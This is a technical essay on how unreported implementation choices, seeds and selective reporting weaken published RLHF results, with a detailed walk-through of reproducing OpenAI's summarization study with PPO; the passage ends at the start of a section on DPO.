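# Hidden implementation choices and the evidential weight of RLHF alignment results

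## How RLHF works and why unreported choices weaken a result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that people recognize more easily than they define, such as helpfulness, tact or good judgment about when to refuse a request. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and remains one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Much of the published evidence that training can make language models more helpful or less harmful consists of comparisons in which a model with RLHF scores higher than the same model without it, or a new variant of the method scores higher than an old one.

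Readers can't judge such a comparison by its score alone. Two teams can follow the same published description and produce different models, because the description omits details such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the scaling of the rewards, the handling of overlong inputs, or the random seed (the number that fixes a training run's randomness). And if a team tried thirty combinations of these settings before choosing one, the score partly reflects that search.

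### From example answers to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks the basic pipeline into three steps: training a model to follow instructions, training a second model to predict human preferences, and optimizing the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying those probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model in this role a policy. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), takes example answers and adjusts $\theta$ to minimize

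$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens in the example. SFT supplies the starting point for the later stages and usually the baseline too, so a badly trained SFT model makes everything after it look good.

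Even this simple stage has details that a methods section can easily omit. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, list more than twenty from reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. For example, when a post exceeds 512 tokens, their code drops the last paragraph instead of cutting the text off mid-sentence. The handling of padding matters more. Software fills short sequences with a padding token so that all sequences in a batch have equal length, and it ignores that token when computing the loss. A common shortcut uses the same token for padding and for "end of answer". The loss then ignores the end marker too, so the model doesn't learn to end its answers.

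Developers could collect more examples and stop there. But it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain. So in the second stage annotators see a prompt and two answers, and mark one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The reward model $r_\phi$ is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimize the average over all pairs of

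$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, the reward model assigns each item a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the item the human chose scores 2 points higher, the reward model assigns that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

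The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so preference data can't fix the absolute level of the reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Teams therefore have to decide where zero lies, which is one reason they normalize rewards (shift or rescale them) before the next stage, and there is more than one sensible way to do it. They also choose the starting values of the extra layer, and published descriptions of that choice can mislead. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's paper gives the spread of those values as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the model's internal width, while OpenAI's code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. At a width of 2,048, the two differ by a factor of about 45. The choice of which token's score counts as the reward matters too. Huang and colleagues' code uses the score at the end-of-answer token, and scores at other positions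 were negative almost every time, so a program that reads the score one token too early will train on quite different rewards.

### Optimizing against the reward

In the third stage the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and over the model's answers, is reward minus $\beta$ times KL:

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

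The second term is the KL penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$ over answers that the current model produces. It is zero while the current model matches the SFT model and grows as the two diverge. The reward model is imperfect, so without the penalty, training may find answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes but that no person would prefer.

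The effect of the penalty strength $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving $\beta$, so a paper that reports $\beta = 0.05$ but omits the reward scaling has not specified how strong the penalty is. Implementations also differ in where they apply the penalty. Lambert notes that PPO code usually subtracts it from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a later algorithm) adds it to the loss as a separate term.

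PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is the algorithm of the early RLHF studies. The current model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a further network, the value function, estimates at each token how well the answer was going to turn out. Comparing outcome with estimate gives the advantage $A_t$, which is positive where things went better than expected. PPO then takes a few steps to maximize the average over tokens of

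$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the batch, so the ratio $\rho_t$ measures how many times likelier the token has become since then. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the cases outside the range work out like this:

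| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 (flat) | no update |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 (sloped) | raise the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 (flat) | no update |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 (sloped) | lower the token's probability |

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved more than 20% in the intended direction. The probability can still move outside that range, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update driven by one token also changes the probabilities of others.

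Whether clipping has any effect depends on the number of gradient steps per batch, which a paper may not report alongside $\varepsilon$. At the first step on a fresh batch, the ratio is exactly 1, so there is nothing to clip. Lambert puts common practice at one to four steps per batch, and with one step $\varepsilon$ has no effect. This holds only if dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, is off. Huang and colleagues turn it off because otherwise the ratios are not 1 at the start and the KL estimate becomes unreliable. Teams also decide whether to rescale advantages to unit variance (whitening), how to average over long and short answers, and whether to cap the size of the reward itself, which some also call clipping. GRPO drops the value function and computes each answer's advantage from the scores of other answers to the same prompt, which removes some of these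 decisions but adds new ones about how to normalize within the group.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains straight on the preference pairs. The idea rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times KL has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the reward-model loss and the prompt term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is the DPO loss:

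$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of answer $y$ from its value in the SFT model. The loss falls as $h_\theta$ increases for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't use sampling during training, a value function or clipping, so fewer choices can go unreported. But results still depend on $\beta$, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the reference model and the origin of the preference pairs.

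After training a model, researchers must choose which benchmark to evaluate it on, which person or model will judge its answers, what correction to make for answer length, and how many answers to sample per prompt. A specification is one complete set of choices for training and evaluating a model. A published RLHF result normally describes one specification, or part of one.

### Forking paths and the remedies from psychology

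*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how researchers in other sciences can honestly report running a single analysis and still publish results that chance could easily have produced. This happens because they would have run a different, equally reasonable analysis had the data looked different. For example, a study might test whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect among men only would fit the theory, and so would an effect among women only, or a difference between the two. Chance can mislead the researchers even if they don't test all of these patterns, because whichever one turned up would have counted as a success. An RLHF team that measures helpfulness and harmlessness, sees a gain in helpfulness and writes the paper about helpfulness has the same problem.

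In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured how much unreported choices can raise the rate of false positives. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher make four common choices after seeing the data: which of two outcome measures to use, whether to add ten more participants per group, whether to adjust for gender, and which of three conditions to compare. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment in which students came out almost a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles (p = .040). The first write-up omitted a third song, a list of other measures, and the team's practice of checking the results after every ten or so participants. It also left out that the difference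 was not significant without an adjustment for the age of the students' fathers (p = .33). They call the problem undisclosed flexibility. Each of the four simulated choices has a rough counterpart in RLHF: choosing among several benchmarks, running extra seeds, deciding whether to correct for length, and leaving variants out of the paper without saying so.

One remedy is to run the alternatives and report the results, which Steegen et al. (2016) call a multiverse analysis. They applied it to a study of fertility, religiosity and voting that Gelman and Loken had also criticized. They listed the defensible ways of preparing the data, mostly taken from the original researchers' other papers, and removed inconsistent combinations. For religiosity in the first of the two experiments, 120 combinations remained, and the reported effect was significant in 7 of them. In the second experiment, 42%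 to 57% of combinations were significant for religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations, so the conclusion there depends on which choices a reader finds persuasive. In a recent guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) observe that such choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical rationale, a description that also fits the settings in a PPO configuration file rather well.

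Such results can be shown with a specification curve. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) plots the estimated effect under every reasonable specification, sorted by size, and marks the choices that produced each estimate beneath it. A specification is reasonable if it is consistent with the theory, expected to be statistically valid, and not redundant with another in the set. The paper tests the method on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It counts 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the sign that the original researchers predicted, but only 37 were significant. Four published critiques had each favored their own analysis, and the plot made it largely unnecessary to decide among them. The method also includes a statistical test of the curve as a whole. People can still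 disagree about which specifications belong on the plot.

Researchers who preregister a study publicly fix its hypotheses, methods and analysis before anyone sees the results. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recommend preregistration as a form of disclosure that others can verify. They put more weight on the plan than on the prediction, so a researcher may register an open question or publish a result that contradicts the hypothesis, and may explore the data freely so long as readers can tell which analyses came first. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, extends the case to studies that use language models as experimental subjects. In her simulation of anchoring bias, 2,430 specifications gave results from strongly positive to strongly negative. She also cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects. This is consistent with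 registration curbing the selection of results, though researchers who register may also differ in what they choose to study.

The two remedies don't replace each other. Steegen et al. object that a preregistered analysis is still one path through the multiverse, chosen in advance and possibly just as arbitrary. Simonsohn and colleagues reply in effect that a researcher can preregister the whole specification curve. For RLHF, the harder obstacle is the expense of training. Re-analyzing a survey in 120 ways takes minutes, but testing a new learning rate or seed means training another model. Vaccaro argues that expense naturally limits searching, which is plausible for studies with human participants. The limit seems weak in language-model training. Lambert reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at one model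 size before the final version. So the runs often exist already, but readers lack an account of them.

### Noise, tuning, selection and bugs

When a reported gain fails to replicate, critics tend to use one term, such as "cherry-picking", for several different faults. It helps to distinguish them because fixing one does not fix another.

Noise between seeds is the variation among runs that share every setting except the seed. It is nobody's fault, and researchers can address it by doing more runs and reporting the spread honestly. Evaluation adds further noise. Lambert gives figures from repeated tests of fully trained versions of Olmo 3, another open model. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA (difficult science questions), 1.24 on AlpacaEval (chat answers that a model judges) and 0.22 on MMLU (general knowledge). These figures come from reasoning models, and most of the benchmarks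 in the set have checkable answers, so they are more relevant to measurement in general than to alignment. AlpacaEval is the closest to what RLHF aims at, and it is among the noisiest. Repeating the test reduces this kind of noise but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

Legitimate tuning is the search for settings that work. A learning rate ten times too high ruins even a good method, so a fair trial requires some search. For a new base model, Lambert advises trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, narrowing the range, and then running several seeds on the best few settings. In principle, training again at the chosen setting with fresh seeds shows whether tuning found a better learning rate or just a lucky seed, because only a better learning rate keeps its advantage. Tuning becomes unfair when researchers tune the new method but leave the baseline at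 its default settings, even if every number in the paper is accurate.

Selective reporting means running many specifications or seeds, or measuring many outcomes, and publishing the favorable ones. It overlaps with tuning because, as Lambert explains, a team that wants to release a good model should train many and keep the best. An unusually good training run produces a better model that people can keep using. This reasoning holds for a claim about one set of trained weights but not for a claim about a method, because the next team to use the method will use its own seed. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from papers that select the best model and then word their conclusions as claims about the method.

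Running more seeds does not correct for a bug. With the shared padding token from the SFT stage, every seed would have the same fault, so averaging over a hundred runs would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A bug that weakens the baseline produces an apparent gain that replicates for anyone who uses the same software. Severe bugs are easy to notice. Lambert describes drops of 10 to 20 points on benchmarks that post-training normally hardly changes. A bug that lowers a score by two points looks like an ordinary result, and finding it takes the code, the library versions, and someone with a reason to look.

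### How much a reported gain is worth

The damage from undisclosed selection can be put in numbers. Define the evidential weight of a report as

$$W = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

Statisticians call $W$ a likelihood ratio. After reading the report, a reader multiplies their prior odds that the claim is true by $W$, so a weight of 1 leaves those odds unchanged.

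Suppose that scores are normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the baseline's score is known exactly. A paper reports a gain of at least 3 points. We can compare two possibilities, that the method's true average gain is 3 points and that it is zero.

With a single run, a true gain of 3 produces a score of 3 or more with probability 0.50. If the true gain is zero, a score that high is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, which has probability 0.067. The weight of the evidence is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.50/0.067, or about 7.5. A reader who began at even odds should now be about 88% confident in the gain.

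Now suppose the team trains ten times with ten seeds and reports the best run. The report appears unless all ten runs fall short, so its probability is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, about 0.999, if the true gain is 3, and $1 - (1-0.067)^{10}$, about 0.50, if the true gain is zero. The weight drops to 2, and the same reader ends up only 67% confident. Even with no true gain, the best of ten runs averages about 3.1 points, so the reported number need not look suspicious.

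A team that trained only once also loses most of the weight of its result if it doesn't say so. Suppose a reader thinks a paper is equally likely to rest on one run or on the best of ten. The probabilities then become 0.75 and 0.28, for a weight of about 2.6.

Disclosure of the ten runs repairs the loss, and more. Suppose the team lists all ten scores and the reader merely counts how many reached 3 points. Each run that did so multiplies the odds by 7.5, and each run that fell short multiplies them by 0.54 (that is, 0.50/0.933):

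| Runs that reached 3 points, out of ten | Evidential weight for a true gain of 3 over zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 (about 37 to 1 against) |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | about 1,000 |

The same sentence in an abstract could describe any of the four rows. In the first row, the full record is strong evidence against the gain that the best run seemed to show. If we know the actual scores and not only the count, the weight is $e^{7.5m - 11.25}$, where $m$ is the average gain over the ten runs. An average of 3 points favors the true gain by about 77,000 to 1, an average of zero counts against it by as much, and an average of 1.5 leaves the question open. Reporting only the maximum discards nearly all of this information.

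Real cases are worse than this calculation, which treats the ten runs as independent and differing only in their seeds. A real search also changes learning rates and reward scaling, so readers need the settings behind each score. The calculation also assumes the baseline score has no error. If the baseline is one noisy run with the same spread, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the weight of a single comparison falls from 7.5 to about 3.5 even if no one selected the best run.

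## Reproducing OpenAI's summarization study: reward normalization, whitening and seeds

Well before anyone trained a chatbot with RLHF, researchers had found that seeds and small coding choices could determine which algorithm looked better. They tested the algorithms on simulated robots, where a program moves the joints of a virtual body and earns reward for traveling forward. These runs take little compute, so one team can do hundreds. The experiments are relevant to the optimizers that RLHF later borrowed, including PPO, but they don't directly measure whether training makes a language model helpful or safe.

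### Seeds and codebases on simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) ten times on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. TRPO is the predecessor of PPO and limits how far each update may move the policy. The researchers split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

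A reader could reasonably distrust that p-value, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the main text doesn't explain why this one was chosen. The experiment does show that an average over five seeds can mislead badly, but not how often that happens.

The comparison of codebases is stronger evidence. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same settings, using five seeds for each. On HalfCheetah, the average final rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. Someone whose new algorithm scores 1,000 could report about five times TRPO's reward or about half of it, depending on which implementation they used. The implementation that came last on HalfCheetah came first on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the differences are not simply due to one broken implementation.

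Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked what such differences had done to PPO's reputation. PPO had beaten TRPO in published comparisons, and people credited its clipping rule. But the standard PPO code also contained nine details that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all, and that the TRPO baseline lacked. Among them were dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, capping rewards, lowering the learning rate during training, and a special way of setting the network's initial weights. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without these details, using at least 80 runs for each average:

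| Algorithm | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points in that comparison, but adding the implementation details to TRPO cuts the lead to 47. Adding them cuts the lead by about half on Walker2d and puts TRPO ahead of PPO on Humanoid.

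For the Humanoid result, Engstrom and colleagues used PPO's details as they stood in OpenAI's code, but for TRPO they searched over combinations of details and added a schedule of their own. The older algorithm therefore got more tuning than the newer one, the reverse of the usual bias. Even allowing for this, the original claim about clipping doesn't hold, because PPO did far worse without the details than with them on all three tasks, even though both versions clip.

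### Rebuilding the study from its code

OpenAI's 2020 study used human comparisons to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, and much of later RLHF builds on it. Reproducing it took two attempts. In a 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues worked from OpenAI's older RLHF code, released with a 2019 paper. Some of the original data was missing or corrupted, and the code ran only on one type of cloud machine. They matched the original learning curves on simple style tasks, such as writing text with a positive sentiment. They gave up on summarization, where a run took almost four days (about $3,000 at the price they quote) and training was brittle.

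Huang and colleagues reproduced the study in their 2024 paper, using Pythia, an open family of language models, at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. They trained the whole pipeline of SFT, reward model and PPO with four seeds at each size. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ throughout. That left little room for picking a lucky setting, though a failed run might only mean that the rate didn't suit that model. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to choose between each new summary and one written by a person, with the order shuffled.

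Several of the twenty-odd details are educated guesses. OpenAI reported a million training episodes but had only 116,722 posts in the relevant set, so Huang and colleagues infer that it went through the posts repeatedly, reshuffling each time. Reading the old code didn't always settle the details either. According to the 2023 post, the summarization code stops generating at the end-of-text token and takes the reward model's score at the token just before it. According to the 2024 paper, written by an overlapping team, the same public code always generates a fixed number of tokens and cuts the text afterward. The paper's own pipeline takes the score at the end-of-text token itself, and scores at those two positions can differ a lot.

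The choice of software library can matter even when every reported setting matches. OpenAI's 2019 code used TensorFlow, and the rebuild used PyTorch. Both include the Adam optimizer, which uses a small number called epsilon to avoid dividing by values close to zero. In TensorFlow, epsilon keeps the value the user gives it. In PyTorch's formula, its effective size starts about thirty times smaller and grows toward that value, so early updates are bigger. Huang and colleagues fed both versions the same recorded data. After two rounds of training, PyTorch's Adam had moved the policy about six times as far, measured by KL, and had triggered clipping 4.4 times as often. When they rewrote Adam in the TensorFlow style, the difference nearly disappeared. The small GPT-2 model performed about equally well with either version, but the larger GPT-2 XL drifted further from its starting point with PyTorch's.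 Readers can't tell which version was used if a methods section gives only "Adam, epsilon $10^{-5}$".

### Ending the answer, and why centering matters

The reward model in this pipeline learns to score a summary only at its end-of-text token. If a summary never ends, there is no valid score to read. Huang and colleagues handle this in three steps:

1. The policy writes 53 tokens, continuing even if it has already produced the end-of-text token.
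2. The code finds the first end-of-text token and replaces everything after it with padding.
3. The reward model scores the result. If there is no end-of-text token, the code discards the score and assigns −1.

This teaches the model to finish within the limit. It also relies on keeping padding separate from the end-of-text token. The code locates the score by finding the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the same token served both purposes, that search would land on the last word instead. The shortcut is easy to find in the wild: the reward model in Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, another open attempt at this task, sets the padding token equal to the end token. A program could still work that way if it read the same position in training and in use. Trouble starts when someone combines parts from two pipelines. (Huang and colleagues also turn dropout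 off in SFT and reward-model training, for consistency with PPO.)

After training the reward model, Huang and colleagues center its scores by computing the average score on the human-written summaries and subtracting it from every score, so that these summaries score 0 on average. Preference data can't determine where zero lies, and adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every possible answer leaves the best policy unchanged, so centering seems inconsequential.

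The fixed −1 breaks that symmetry. Adding $c$ to the score $r$ of a finished summary increases the gap between it and an unfinished one from $r + 1$ to $r + c + 1$, because the unfinished one stays at −1. Under the closed-form solution from the previous section, this multiplies the odds of a finished summary by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Training never gets that close to the theoretical optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

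Without centering, the lead would be close to arbitrary. The average score on validation data was 0.9 for the 2.8B reward models and 4.8 for the 6.9B ones, and among the 2.8B models it varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4. (These figures appear to predate centering, since the printed scores of human summaries lie close to zero.)

Even with centering, the rule can give the policy a higher score for failing to finish a summary early in training. Huang and colleagues show two complete summaries by a 1B SFT model that score −3.4 and −4.0 under a 6.9B reward model, both lower than the −1 that the rule gives to a summary that never ends. The trained models did learn to finish, presumably because their summaries soon scored above −1 and the SFT model seldom failed to finish.

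The −1 comes from OpenAI's 2019 study, which used it to penalize text without a period in the right place. That study rescaled rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, so −1 meant one standard deviation below average. The summarization pipeline adjusts only the mean. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9, so the same −1 is only about half to three quarters of a standard deviation below a typical human summary.

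Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used library built on the 2024 paper, also recommends the trick, but the library's code subtracts a penalty from an unfinished answer's score instead of replacing the score. Centering is then harmless again, because it shifts the scores of finished and unfinished answers by the same constant. However, the unfinished answer's score still comes from a position where the reward model was never trained to score anything. A paper that mentions "an end-of-text penalty of 1" could mean either rule.

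### Scaling and whitening

Dividing rewards by a number seems as innocent as centering them. What it does depends on whether the KL penalty is divided too. PPO code gives each token its own reward,

$$x_t = -\beta k_t + \begin{cases} r & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad k_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

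so the reward model's score $r$ arrives once, at the end, while every token pays its share of the penalty. If a program divides only the score by $s$, the best policy changes as if $\beta$ had been multiplied by $s$, just as doubling the reward had the effect of halving $\beta$. For the reward models above, dividing by the standard deviation would turn a reported $\beta$ of 0.05 into an effective value between 0.07 and 0.10.

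Whitening, which Huang and colleagues treat as optional, acts on the token rewards after the score and the penalty have been combined. The code subtracts the mean $m$ of the token rewards, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and then either adds the mean back or leaves it out, depending on a flag called `shift_mean`. The paper's prose describes adding the mean back when the flag is true, but the printed function adds it back when the flag is false. A test in the 2023 post confirms the function's behavior. With the flag set to false, nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6, still have a mean of 1.6 after whitening.

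OpenAI's code whitens rewards with the flag set to false, so each token's reward becomes

$$\frac{x_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{x_t}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

The first term is harmless, because it shrinks or stretches score and penalty together. The second is a constant that every token receives, so its total grows with the length of the answer. For an answer of $L$ tokens, adding up the whitened rewards and multiplying by $s$ gives

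$$\sum_t x_t + L\,m\,(s - 1).$$

The whitened objective therefore contains an unintended bonus or penalty for length. Its sign depends on $m$ and on whether $s$ is above or below 1. Whitening the advantages later doesn't remove it, because the constant has already changed the estimated value of writing another token compared with stopping.

Some made-up but plausible numbers show the size. Take summaries of 30 tokens that score 3 points, with $\beta = 0.05$ and a KL of 0.5 per token. Then $m = 0.075$ and $s = 0.54$. If the summaries score −3 instead, $m$ is −0.125 and $s$ is unchanged. The table gives the extra effect of making one answer ten tokens longer, in the reward model's original points:

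| Treatment of token rewards | Summaries scoring 3 | Summaries scoring −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by $s$ only | 0 | 0 |
| Whiten and restore the mean (the code) | −0.35 | +0.58 |
| Whiten and leave the mean at zero (the prose) | −0.75 | +1.25 |

The first row resembles the reward scaling in the robot code that Engstrom and colleagues examined, which divides rewards by a running standard deviation without subtracting the mean. If a model's summaries have negative scores at first and positive scores later, the methods in the other two rows would push it first toward longer summaries and then toward shorter ones.

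For the rewards in this study, whether whitening favors a particular length depends on how the surrounding program handles padding, not on the function alone. The printed function has no mask, so it averages over every position it receives. If the program passes all 53 positions, leaves the constant in the padded ones and counts them toward the return, every answer's return includes the constant 53 times and the length effect cancels. If the program resets padded positions to zero after whitening, the effect comes back, with somewhat different values of $m$ and $s$. Libraries can avoid part of this ambiguity by whitening over response tokens only, as verl does for advantages.

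All this is arithmetic on the published function. Huang and colleagues didn't test it as an explanation, but they did train models with and without reward whitening, and whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. The calculation predicts shorter summaries once scores have become positive, if padding is masked. But the change of scale could also have disrupted training by itself. The value function starts as a copy of the reward model and has a fixed clipping range of 0.2, and in the example whitening nearly doubles the size of the rewards it has to predict. Training with plain division by $s$ would help to separate the two explanations, because it would keep the change of scale but drop the per-token constant.

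Practical advice on scaling differs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends normalizing the reward model's scores with a running mean and standard deviation, capping them, and only then adding the KL penalty. This avoids the per-token constant, since the score arrives once per answer, but it changes the effective $\beta$. A copy of an older trainer from Hugging Face offers a similar procedure as an option, with or without subtracting the mean. The current Hugging Face trainer has reward whitening instead, off by default, and OpenRLHF, another library, puts reward normalization behind a command-line switch. The recommendations don't strictly contradict one another, because they concern different operations at different points in the program. But "we normalized the rewards" describes all of them. (GRPO normalizes within groups of answers to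 one prompt, which brings its own complications.)

### How much of the gain is length

The whitened and unwhitened models performed about equally well when their summaries were the same length, so most of the apparent loss of quality coincided with shorter summaries. Readers would have concluded that whitening makes summaries worse if Huang and colleagues had reported only the overall win rate, or that it has no effect if they had reported only the comparison at equal length.

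Length also complicates the more important comparison, between PPO and SFT. PPO summaries won more often, but they were longer. Huang and colleagues therefore grouped summaries by the ratio of their length to that of the human-written one, and PPO still beat SFT in every group. The main plot shows one seed of the 6.9B model, and an appendix shows other seeds and sizes. The result is good evidence that PPO did more than make summaries longer.

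It is unclear whether win rates should be corrected for length. Within each group of models, longer summaries won more often, and Huang and colleagues suggest that either GPT-3.5 may be biased toward length or longer summaries may be better. The second explanation is quite plausible with a limit of 53 tokens, since a few more words can add another fact from the post. In that case, correcting for length would remove part of a real improvement. Like most users, I would expect bias toward length to matter more for a chatbot with no such limit.

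*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found a stronger effect of length on other tasks. In three RLHF settings, most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Training models with a reward based only on length also reproduced most of the measured improvement over SFT. Together with the summarization result, this suggests that the share of a gain due to length varies considerably between tasks, so researchers need to measure it in each study.

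Later benchmarks correct for answer length. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This adjusts the score but doesn't shorten the model's answers. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post on training with PPO, reports that some models did well on the length-controlled score but were "still extremely yappy."

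### What four seeds revealed

The best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of comparisons with human-written summaries. At 1B, two of the four seeds failed through over-optimization, which the KL penalty is supposed to prevent. Both reached a higher training reward than the other two, even after subtracting the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. They had drifted far from the SFT model, with a KL of around 50 in one run and 85 in the other, and their summaries ran words together without spaces.

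The reward models' overall accuracy gave little warning. At 1B it was 62.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across seeds. Accuracy varied far more with the test data, and the 1B models averaged 51% on one batch of human judgments, about chance, and 77% on another. Agreement with GPT-3.5, which later judged the policies, was a better clue. The 1B reward models agreed with it only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B, so a high reward-model score for a 1B policy was no particular reason to expect a good rating from GPT-3.5.

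Two of the four 1B runs collapsed. Judging by these runs, a team that trained only one would have had an even chance of reporting a success or a collapse. A team that trained all four and kept the one with the highest training reward would have kept a collapsed run, and selecting by win rate would have hidden both failures. Four seeds were enough to reveal the instability but too few to measure it, since two failures in four are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. Nobody tried a lower learning rate at 1B, so we can't say whether the instability comes from PPO at this size or from the shared learning rate.

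The results for the larger models are more reassuring. Huang and colleagues reproduced the finding that RLHF summaries improve as models grow, using different base models, a different software library and no search over learning rates. Larger models had better SFT scores, more accurate reward models and higher final win rates. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. Because the team published all four seeds, including the failures, this result is much stronger evidence than a single best run would be.

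PPO can work even at the 1B size. Hugging Face took an SFT model and a reward model from the 2024 paper and trained a 1B policy with its own PPO code. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for SFT. This was a single run with a newer judge, so the results can't be compared directly with the earlier win rates. The settings also differ slightly. The published command doesn't set Adam's epsilon, which has a documented default of $10^{-8}$, whereas Huang and colleagues used $10^{-5}$.

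## How far learning rate and KL strength move a DPO result

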